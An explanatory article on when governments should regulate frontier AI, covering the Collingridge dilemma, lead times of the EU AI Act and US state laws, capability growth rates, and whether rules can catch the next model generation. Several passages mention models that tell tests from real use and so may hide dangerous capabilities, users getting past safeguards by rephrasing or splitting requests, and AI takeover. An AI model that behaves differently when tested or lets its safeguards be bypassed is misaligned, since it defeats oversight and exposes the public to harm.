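# Regulating AI before or after dangerous capabilities appear: can rules be in place in time?

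## What does it mean to regulate AI before or after a danger appears?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) for many purposes, such as protecting privacy and preventing discrimination. A smaller group of laws and proposals concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that a highly capable AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or cripple critical infrastructure, or could escape human control. Harm on that scale has not happened yet, so legislators who want to prevent it have to decide when to make rules as well as what the rules should require.

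Suppose a legislature in 2023 is considering a bill on AI-assisted biological weapons. The bill would require AI companies to test each new model for its ability to help a beginner produce a pathogen, and would ban the release of any model that fails. No model on the market gives a beginner serious help. Supporters of the bill argue that the next one might, and that it would be too late to start work on a law then. Opponents answer that nobody has a reliable test for this ability, and that a badly drafted law would burden medical research to prevent a danger that may never appear.

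The bill is invented, but it reflects real circumstances. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) judged that models did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, but thought it prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation could have them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

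### Pre-emptive and reactive rules

Pre-emptive regulation means rules that a government makes before anyone has shown that the danger they address exists. Reactive regulation means rules made after someone has observed an actual harm or a dangerous capability (an ability of a model that could cause or enable severe harm). Pre-emptive regulation is different from federal preemption, the US legal doctrine that federal law overrides state law. A federal statute that preempts state AI laws could set safety rules before or after a danger appears, or set none at all.

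The line between regulating before and after a danger appears is less sharp than the definitions suggest. The 2025 test results were warning signs, meaning results, incidents or limited harms that show a larger danger may be near. The developers had failed to rule out the danger, though they had not demonstrated it either. A law passed in response would be reactive because it followed the tests, but also pre-emptive because it came before the weapon.

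A statute also needs standards, staff, information and enforcement powers to work, and a regime is the law together with all of these. Its lead time runs from the decision to seek it until it can constrain a developer. Developers here are the few companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They release new models every few months and, less often, a new model generation, which is a major step in capability such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

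### The stages at which a rule can take effect

The date a government makes a rule is separate from the stage of a model's life at which the rule applies. A legislature can pass a liability law years before any accident, but the law will apply only after one happens.

The earliest stage is before training, the long and expensive computation that produces the model. A rule at this stage can require a licence, a risk assessment or simply notice to the government. David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argued in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that states should define which systems are too risky to develop and demand safety guarantees before work on them starts. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, policy researchers at two think tanks in Washington who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, favoured a much lighter rule, a registry where developers would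 report their planned and completed models, the computing power involved and any test results.

Before release, a rule can require the developer to test the finished model, give outside experts access to it, and withhold or restrict it if the results are bad. Janků observed that the first wave of AI policy, including the European Union's AI Act, focused on this stage. After release, a rule can require the company to monitor use, report incidents and tighten safeguards when someone discovers a new ability. These measures work reasonably well for a model that the company runs on its own servers, but poorly for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

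After harm has occurred, courts can still punish those responsible and compensate victims, even if the government has passed no rules for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws from the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released an early internet worm in 1988, the lesson that where no specific regime exists, oversight falls to the courts, which apply existing tort, criminal and contract law. Bengio and colleagues doubt that those laws fit AI well, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Lawsuits also could not remedy an engineered epidemic, because no award could undo it and no company could pay for the damage. The threat of a lawsuit may still make developers more careful beforehand, but only to the extent that they expect to be found out and to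 be able to pay.

### Three meanings of "the risk arrives"

People who say that rules must be ready before the risk arrives may mean before a dangerous capability exists inside a company, before it is widely available, or before it does harm. These events can be months or years apart, so rules that are in place before any harm occurs may still come after the capability has been developed or become widely available.

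A capability can exist inside a company without the public knowing. Leading developers have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, as Bengio and colleagues note, and they keep much of what they learn from testing private. The risks of theft and of a model acting against its developer's wishes begin once the capability exists, so a rule that applies only from release starts too late to address them when they first arise.

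The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, during which hospitals, software vendors or makers of synthetic DNA can prepare. Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how long it had lasted, but warned that they were not necessarily typical. OpenFold, an openly available model that predicts the structure of proteins, matched DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 after about two years. DeepMind had a language model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Meta gave selected researchers access to its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites.

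Harm is the easiest of the three events to recognise and the worst one to wait for. But even the first event, the appearance of the capability, is hard to date, as the biological case shows. Researchers measure how much a model helps people through uplift studies, which compare a group that attempts a task with the model to a group that has, say, only the internet. Early studies found little or no statistically significant effect. A more recent one, according to Bengio and colleagues, found that a model without relevant safeguards helped substantially on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. The earlier studies were small, their participants may have been unrepresentative, and newer models quickly made them obsolete. Researchers also cannot lawfully have participants make a real weapon, so they use harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria. One test found that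 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but it did not establish that a novice with o3 could produce a virus. A legislature that plans to act "once the capability exists" may therefore find that experts still disagree about whether it does.

### The dilemma of control, the pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

The problem of when to regulate a technology is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early on, when society can control a technology, it does not know enough about the harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

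As a technology spreads, people learn more about its effects, but it becomes harder to control. Many effects appear only after the technology has been deployed at scale, and firms, workers and customers who come to depend on it resist changes to it. AI is already partway through this process. By the time Bengio and colleagues wrote, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, and a small number of models supported applications in health care, finance and education.

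*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues against fatalistic readings of Collingridge, who did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised keeping decisions correctable by holding several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and avoiding dependence on a few very large, capital-intensive installations. The frontier AI industry has enormous data centres and only a handful of developers, so it looks rather like what he advised against.

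Later experience also suggests that the dilemma is milder in some fields than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, separates the two conditions for managing a risk, knowledge and control, and observes that a new technology may cause harm through a mechanism that is already well understood. Industrial democracies have handled many such risks well, but they have had more trouble with risks whose causes are newly identified and with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined. AI-assisted biological weapons belong partly to both groups. Scientists know how pathogens spread, and governments know that an attacker would probably need synthetic DNA, which suppliers can screen, but they do not know how much a given model adds to the danger. Loss of human control over an AI system is a harder case, because the mechanism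 itself is in dispute.

A second idea is the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. As an example of what can go wrong in the meantime, they point to some rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Training compute once tracked capability fairly closely, but developers then learned to improve results by spending more computing power when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count.

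The same report calls its version of the problem the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change rapidly, but evidence about new risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Some early efforts to regulate cyber activities went too far, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Matthijs Maas on global AI governance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* emphasizes the danger of waiting. It treats the most extreme predictions of risk as uncertain, but says that if they are right, inaction would be extremely harmful.

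These problems overlap, and writers often treat them as one, but they need different remedies. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would have solved the pacing problem but would still not know what to put in the law. Better testing would ease the evidence dilemma but would not help a regulator that lacked staff. And a government that could act quickly and had good evidence might still be unable to impose changes on a product because too many people already depended on it, as Collingridge feared.

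### Why frontier models push rules earlier

Anderljung and colleagues named three difficulties that set frontier models apart from most other software. Each is a reason to regulate these models sooner than a government would regulate an ordinary product.

The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that a dangerous ability can appear without anyone having planned or noticed it. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to emerge abruptly. Some researchers dispute that these jumps are real. Users have also found new abilities after release by training the model on extra data, connecting it to tools such as search engines, or telling it to reason step by step. A rule that applies only to models already known to be dangerous would miss these cases, so the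 duty to test has to cover any model that could be dangerous.

The limits of testing before release have grown. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

The "deployment safety problem" is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. Users can get around safeguards by disguising their requests, and the same request can be innocent or malicious depending on facts the company cannot see. Getting around safeguards had become harder by 2026, but users could still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. While that remains true, preventing harm depends largely on the decision whether to release a model, and a regulator who first examines it after release has lost the strongest means of control.

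The "proliferation problem" requires the earliest rules. Far more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one, because training one is very expensive and using one is cheap. They can get the model if its developer releases it openly, another developer imitates it, or someone steals it. Theft is possible before the company has released anything, so rules on the security of the model's parameters have to apply during development. Once the parameters are public, the loss is clearly irreversible, meaning that there is no acceptable way to undo it.

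The argument for regulating before a danger appears makes a better case for acting early than for any particular rule. If nobody can predict which capabilities will appear, a regulator cannot easily say in advance what to forbid. Toner and Fist thought in 2023 that it would be premature to write particular tests into law, because experts had not agreed on a set of tests and the agencies lacked the staff to run them. In a summary of the 2023 paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager conceded that the next generation of AI might prove less risky than they feared and that they did not yet know which preliminary measures would be most useful. They also noted that some of their co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and said that suspicion of bias was healthy.

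### Four answers

Policy writers have drawn four main conclusions from this. The first is to regulate now, with binding standards, mandatory testing and perhaps licences for frontier developers, because a regime begun after the danger appears would not be ready in time. The second, associated with the American policy analyst Dean Ball, is to wait for evidence and so preserve option value, the benefit a government gets from keeping a choice open until it knows more. The third is to agree now on if-then commitments, which require a set response as soon as a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. The fourth is to build capacity now by acquiring expert staff, access to information and reserve powers, which are legal powers granted in advance for use only under stated conditions. This fourth approach includes the proposal known as radical optionality.

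## How long does it take to put a regime in place?

Each of the four answers depends on an assumption about how long a regime takes to build. A government that could build one in three months would lose little by waiting for evidence. But if it needs five years, it has to start long before a dangerous capability appears, even on a rule that takes effect only once the capability does. Recent AI laws have varied widely in how long they took. California needed about 12 months from the introduction of a bill to the first binding duties on frontier developers. The European Union needed about 63 months from the proposal of its AI Act to the day its regulator could fine a frontier developer.

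### From proposal to first enforcement

Putting a regime in place involves six stages. Someone proposes a law, a legislature passes it, and it enters into force, though its duties may begin to apply only later. Standards bodies or regulators then spell out in technical detail how companies can comply. An agency hires people who can check whether they do. Finally, the agency uses its powers for the first time.

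The EU's AI Act took 38 months just to pass. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU signed it on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, were added after the original proposal. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Leicht recalled that safety advocates pushed for these rules during the negotiations, then had to help rescue the whole bill when it nearly failed.

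The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists dates from February 2025, for prohibited practices, to August 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce this for the first year. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers had to notify it when they knew they were building one of the most advanced models, and had to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, relied on what it called technical compliance dialogues.

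Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to request information and access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also request that a developer withdraw or recall a model. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

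The AI Office first used these powers within weeks, about 64 months after the proposal, when it sent formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned the security of models, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. These requests are a preliminary step. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

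The technical stages caused the worst delay. The act's rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in employment or law enforcement, were due to apply from August 2026. Companies needed standards explaining how to comply, and member states needed authorities to supervise them, but both were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, says these delays made the compliance burden heavier than expected. It postpones most of the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the first deadline it postponed.

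Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their supervisory authorities, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number had notified the Commission of their official contact point. Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had done so, while Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent notifications that still depended on a final national decision.

American states passed their laws much faster. California's SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it 265 days later, on 29 September, as his office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took 267 days, from introduction on 27 March 2025 to signature on 19 December, according to BillTrack50's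 *NY S06953* (2025). However, SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Counting from that earlier bill, California took most of two years.

The two states differed more in how long their laws took to take effect after signature. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after it was signed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the RAISE Act takes effect, which is more than 12 months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it.

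New York spent part of that year rewriting the law. When Hochul signed the first version, she objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she had agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The first version would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The replacement is closer to California's transparency law, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts its maximum fines at $1 million and $3 million. Because the law never took effect in the form Hochul first signed, the date of that signing understates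 how long the regime took to put in place.

The states also required less than the EU did. A company can publish a safety framework or report an incident without waiting for a harmonised technical standard, and a small office can review these submissions. Within the EU, too, the duties for general-purpose models began on time, while the high-risk rules, which depended on standards and on authorities in 27 countries, were delayed.

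### Which stages can overlap

A government can start hiring before it has a law to enforce. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 without regulating frontier development. Leicht argues that such institutes meet far less resistance than binding rules, because the affected industry has little to object to until an institute receives a contentious mandate. New York announced an independent evaluation centre in January 2026, while the legislature was still amending the RAISE Act. The centre, based at Binghamton University, will help the state's new AI office review the safety frameworks that companies submit.

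New York also saved time by placing that office inside its existing Department of Financial Services. But according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state's attorney general did not announce a dedicated AI enforcement unit until 17 November 2026, about six weeks before the law was to take effect.

Drafters can work out the technical details during the period that most laws allow between passage and application. The EU did this for general-purpose models with a code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties. The code was due on 2 May 2025, and the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Drafters can start earlier, while a bill is still before the legislature, but they risk writing details for clauses that the legislature then changes, as New York's did.

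Supervision can also start before enforcement. The AI Office spent a year receiving information from developers and discussing their methods before it gained its enforcement powers. This gave its staff some practice and developers time to correct mistakes, though a developer that refused to cooperate faced no penalty during that year.

Some steps have to happen in order. The legislature must pass a law before companies have a duty to follow it, the duty must apply before an agency can punish a breach, and a standard must be finished before companies can meet it. Lead time is therefore the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, and hiring more inspectors will not shorten it if they are waiting for a standard. Getting the law passed is likely to be the longest part for a disclosure law, while much of the time may come after the vote for a law that requires certified testing.

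### The laws compared

Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond neighbouring states' disclosure rules by adding independent audits. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, which leaves time to decide what an auditor should check.

The United Kingdom has not reached the first stage. The government elected in July 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful AI systems, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not yet delivered it. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026, published 26 months after the election, listed no frontier AI bill.

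The table counts months from the formal proposal, rounded to the nearest month, except where it says otherwise.

| Law | What it requires | Dates | Months | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers must document their models, and those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. | Proposed 21 April 2021; signed 13 June 2024; in force 1 August 2024; duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | 38 to signature; 39 to entry into force; 51 to duties; 63 to enforcement | EUR-Lex; European Commission |
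| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers must meet requirements such as risk management before they sell AI for sensitive uses. | Duties 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 79 or 87 to duties | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. | Introduced 7 January 2025; signed 29 September 2025; in effect 1 January 2026 | 9 to signature; 12 to effect | BillTrack50; Governor of California; Goodwin |
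| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. | Introduced 27 March 2025; signed 19 December 2025; replacement signed 27 March 2026; in effect 1 January 2027 | 9 to first signature; 12 to replacement; 21 to effect | BillTrack50; BillSponsor; New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers must meet duties similar to California's and undergo independent safety audits. | In effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | At least 12 from effect to audits | The Paypers for the start in 2027 |
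| United Kingdom, frontier bill | The promised law would cover the most powerful AI systems, but the government has published no requirements. | Government elected July 2024; no bill by September 2026 | 26 since the election | Ritchie and colleagues for the promise |

### How far models move in the meantime

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that a model's lead on this index lasted a median of about seven weeks. If every lead were that long, the lead would change about 15 times in 24 months, and about twice in the three months between when SB 53 was signed and when it took effect. The true number would be lower if a few models led for much longer. A change of leader also need not mean a new model generation, since a new release can take first place by a small margin.

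METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that it has more recently doubled about every four months, and the AI company Anthropic gives the same figure in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

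A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a lead time of L months. Over 24 months, slightly longer than New York's lead time of 21, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 doublings, or about 11-fold growth, and a four-month doubling time gives six doublings, or 64-fold growth. Over California's 12 months, growth would be about 3-fold at the slower rate and 8-fold at the faster one. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days, which would give nearly 300-fold growth in two years.

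Two models show how much AI capabilities grew during the EU's year without enforcement powers. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than four times GPT-5's. The AI Office would not get its enforcement powers for over four more months.

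METR warns against reading its numbers too precisely. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it cannot say how far beyond that point the newest models have gone. In March 2026, a correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The measurements are also based on a 50% success rate, and failing half the time matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on a model.

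Above all, the time horizon measures task length rather than danger, so a model with a horizon 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. Longer horizons may matter for cyberattacks, which can require many steps in sequence, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can help a novice with laboratory work. A small gain in a skill needed to cause harm could also be more dangerous than a large gain in general ability.

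Rules that name particular tests or safeguards fare worst in this comparison, because drafters choose them to suit the models of the day. At the two rates above, a list written 24 months before it takes effect would describe models with between an eleventh and a sixty-fourth of the horizon of those current when it does. A general duty to assess and reduce serious risks stays relevant longer because it applies to each new model, but it still requires a regulator that knows what a good assessment of that model would look like.

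### Faster routes and what they gave up

An executive order can bypass the legislature. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to make developers report on their most powerful models, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the requirement. But an executive order is easier to undo than a statute. Leicht wrote in December 2024 that Biden's order was in peril, as were the power and reach of the American AI Safety Institute that depended on it. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A new president can also stop enforcing a statute, but needs Congress to repeal it.

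The EU's code of practice served in place of formal standards and took a fraction of the time, and most of the relevant developers signed it. However, it has less force because a developer may decline to sign and show compliance in another way, so the AI Office cannot treat the code as a uniform set of rules. Its force comes from the AI Act, which took 38 months to pass.

Britain relied on existing law. From 2022 its government told established regulators to deal with AI used in their sectors, which required no new statute or agency. Ritchie and colleagues note that the government had already acknowledged the drawbacks of working sector by sector, including contradictory approaches and overlapping responsibilities. For catastrophic risk, the larger drawback was that the development of frontier models remained unregulated.

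A government that already has a regime can amend it faster than it could build a new one. The AI Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the act it amended. It also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission identified this gap in a review of 22 May 2026, and the ban was set to apply from 2 December, little more than six months later. Legislators could attach the ban to a bill that was already open, and "nudification" apps were already in wide use, so they did not have to argue about a hypothetical danger.

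## If the next generation of models is dangerous, is it already too late to regulate it?

In 2023 Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the most urgent task for governments was to regulate frontier models properly, "especially the next generation of models, and maybe the generation after that". Recent AI laws have had lead times of between 12 and 63 months. If the next generation arrives sooner than that, a government that starts work after hearing his advice will not have rules in place for it.

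The same comparison can support the stronger conclusion that governments should give up on regulating the next generation of models and write rules for a later one. Policy writers usually state the parts of this argument separately, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. A regime that a government begins now needs a lead time of L months before it can constrain a developer.
2. The next model generation will arrive in r months, and r is smaller than L.
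3. A regime cannot govern a generation that arrives before the regime works.
4. Therefore no regime begun now can govern the next generation.
5. Legislators should therefore aim at the first generation that a regime begun now can catch.

Anderljung did not draw this conclusion. He said he would put a licensing regime in place that day if he could. Asked to choose between a guaranteed regime immediately and one a year later, he leaned slightly towards waiting, though without much confidence, because regulators might by then be able to specify exactly which tests a developer should run. He was worried about the quality of early rules, which the argument above does not consider because it is only about timing.

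### The first generation a regime can catch

Let the next generation arrive in r months and let others follow every G months. Generation number n then arrives in month r + (n − 1)G, and the regime catches it if that month is no earlier than L. The first generation it catches is therefore

n = 1 + ⌈(L − r)/G⌉ if L is greater than r, and n = 1 if it is not.

The brackets mean that the result is rounded up to a whole number. With a lead time of 24 months, a next generation due in three months and a new one every six months after that, (24 − 3)/6 is 3.5, which rounds up to 4. Four generations therefore arrive before the regime is in place, and the first one it covers is the fifth, in month 27. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

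| Lead time L (months) | Next generation r (months) | Spacing G (months) | First generation caught | Month it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 6 | 5th | 27 |
| 21 | 3 | 6 | 4th | 21 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 3rd | 15 |
| 63 | 3 | 6 | 11th | 63 |
| 24 | 3 | 12 | 3rd | 27 |
| 24 | 3 | 29 | 2nd | 32 |

Six months is closer to the gap between releases than the gap between true generations. Epoch AI dates GPT-4 to March 2023 and GPT-5 to August 2025, almost 29 months apart, and the last row uses that figure. The spacing has a large effect on how many generations the regime misses but much less on when it first catches one, which is always between month L and month L + G, so "five generations too late" and "two generations too late" can describe nearly the same delay.

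Because of the rounding, a small change in lead time can matter a great deal or not at all. In the first example, a government that saves three months has rules ready in time for the fourth generation instead of the fifth. If it takes three months longer, the rules are still ready for the fifth, but if it takes four months longer, they aren't ready until the sixth.

### When nobody knows the date

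The formula treats r as known, but forecasts of it are unreliable. According to *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, GPT-5 or its equivalent was widely expected by early 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. Predicting which generation will be dangerous is even harder, so a legislator may do better to assign probabilities to the dates when the danger could arrive.

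Suppose, for illustration, that the danger has a 20% chance of arriving in the first year, 20% in the second, 15% in each of the third and fourth, and 30% later. If a government starts now on rules that take 24 months to put in place, they will be in force before the danger arrives in 60% of cases. If it starts a year late, the rules take effect after month 36, and the share falls to 45%. If it starts now and shortens the lead time to 12 months, the share rises to 80%.

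Only the finishing date matters in this calculation, so starting a year late has the same effect as drafting for an extra year. A government that waited a year, used it to prepare, and then finished the regime in 12 months would do as well as one that began a 24-month project today. A government that waited without preparing would lose 15 percentage points.

On these numbers, it is already too late in 40% of cases, and the 24-month regime is in time in the other 60%. Each month of delay beyond month 24 lowers the chance of being in time by another 1.25 percentage points, which is a reason to start at once. When the 24-month regime is in time, the danger arrives in the third or fourth year in half of the cases and after the fourth year in the other half. The drafters should therefore write for models that are at least two years away and may be more than four years away.

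Regulating faster can also sacrifice too much effectiveness. Suppose a regime that takes 24 months has a 60% chance of being in place in time and, when it is, prevents the harm 80% of the time. It then prevents the harm in 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%, of all cases. A 12-month regime with an 80% chance of being in time, but which works only 60% of the time, does no better. Halving the lead time is therefore worthwhile only if the regime loses less than a quarter of its effectiveness. This matters because the quickest laws so far have been disclosure laws, which let developers decide whether to release a model.

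### Weaknesses in the argument

The first step of the argument assumes that all the rules take equally long to prepare, but some can be ready sooner than others. If the next generation is three months away, a licensing system that takes 24 months will come too late, but a reporting duty that an agency can impose in three months will be in place in time. For example, President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities.

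Existing powers to act on such information were much weaker. Anderljung and colleagues observed in January 2024 that the Commerce Department might learn that a dangerous model was about to be deployed without adequate safeguards and have no clear means of stopping it. They listed powers the government might try, including the president's emergency authorities, the Federal Trade Commission's powers against unfair business practices, and the Department of Energy's authority to prevent the spread of capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction. None of these had been designed for AI models, so officials would have had to interpret them broadly during an emergency, with no assurance that a court would agree.

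Voluntary arrangements need no legislation. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House had a voluntary framework in 2026 for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it did not cover open-weight models.

The second step assumes that nobody can control when the next generation arrives. In the interview, Anderljung mentioned a rule that would change the arrival date by letting developers train a new model only if it was no more than a fixed multiple of the size of the last one they had shown to be sufficiently safe. Such a rule would lengthen r and G instead of shortening L. But it would need a legal basis with its own lead time, so it could hardly delay the next generation unless developers agreed to it voluntarily.

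The third step is too strong for models that stay on a company's servers. A regulator that gains its powers after release can still order the company to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. The EU AI Act applies to older general-purpose models in this way. But the step holds for open-weight models, and for any harm a model causes before the regulator can act.

One problem with aiming rules at a later generation of models is that drafters know less about it. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how this affected the EU AI Act. The drafters first targeted deployed systems, but the field moved to general-purpose models. They then added compute thresholds and duties that apply before deployment, but the field moved again, which required further adjustments in the code of practice. In his interview, Anderljung described a partial remedy in which the statute sets out the intended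 outcomes and a regulator updates the technical requirements. This keeps the law usable for longer but leaves more decisions to unelected officials.

Aiming later can also become an excuse for neglecting the near case. In the probability example, the danger arrives within two years in 40% of cases, and a regime that starts working in the third year cannot prevent it. The argument can also be made every year, since there is always a next generation that is too close to regulate. A legislature that planned for a later generation but did not start work would eventually find that one too close as well. A Lawfare article supporting California's SB 1047 warned that even a flexible, wait-and-see approach risked delaying restrictions until far too late. The first four steps of the argument fit this warning at least as well as they fit the advice to aim later.

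### If the danger builds up gradually

If the danger builds up gradually rather than arriving on a particular date, a regime that misses the beginning can still prevent most of the harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months. Suppose the harm done each month grew at that rate for four years. The first two years would then account for (2³ − 1)/(2⁶ − 1), or 7/63, of the total, which is about 11%. A regime that began to work after two years would be in time for the other 89%.

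A single engineered epidemic could do more damage than years of petty cybercrime, and the damage would come all at once. Leicht argued in 2024 that safety advocates might have done better to wait until the risks were more tangible, but he admitted that his argument depended on danger rising fairly smoothly and would be less persuasive if it jumped without a large warning first.

AI capabilities have sometimes risen at a pace observers could follow and sometimes jumped suddenly. The rise in chemistry and biology was fast but could be followed. Models first matched AISI's expert baseline on open-ended questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. In April 2026, however, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. These jumps were larger than a regulator would have predicted from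 the earlier trend.

### Too late for what?

Whether it is too late also depends on what the rules are supposed to prevent. *The date of AI Takeover*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly, may come years before the catastrophe itself. On this view, rules could be in place well before any visible harm and still be too late.

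With misuse, by contrast, rules can take effect after a model's release and still be in time to prevent harm, because most of the people who would misuse the capability cannot get it yet. Helen Toner builds a strategy on this delay, the adaptation buffer, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

The buffer exists because only a few companies can afford the rising cost of training the world's best model, but the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls quickly once a model has reached it. Toner therefore separates frontier targets, such as tracking how fast AI is advancing, from fixed-capability targets, such as stopping novices from engineering smallpox. A government can track the frontier by watching the few largest projects. Stopping novices means dealing with a fixed level of ability that becomes cheaper and more widely available every year.

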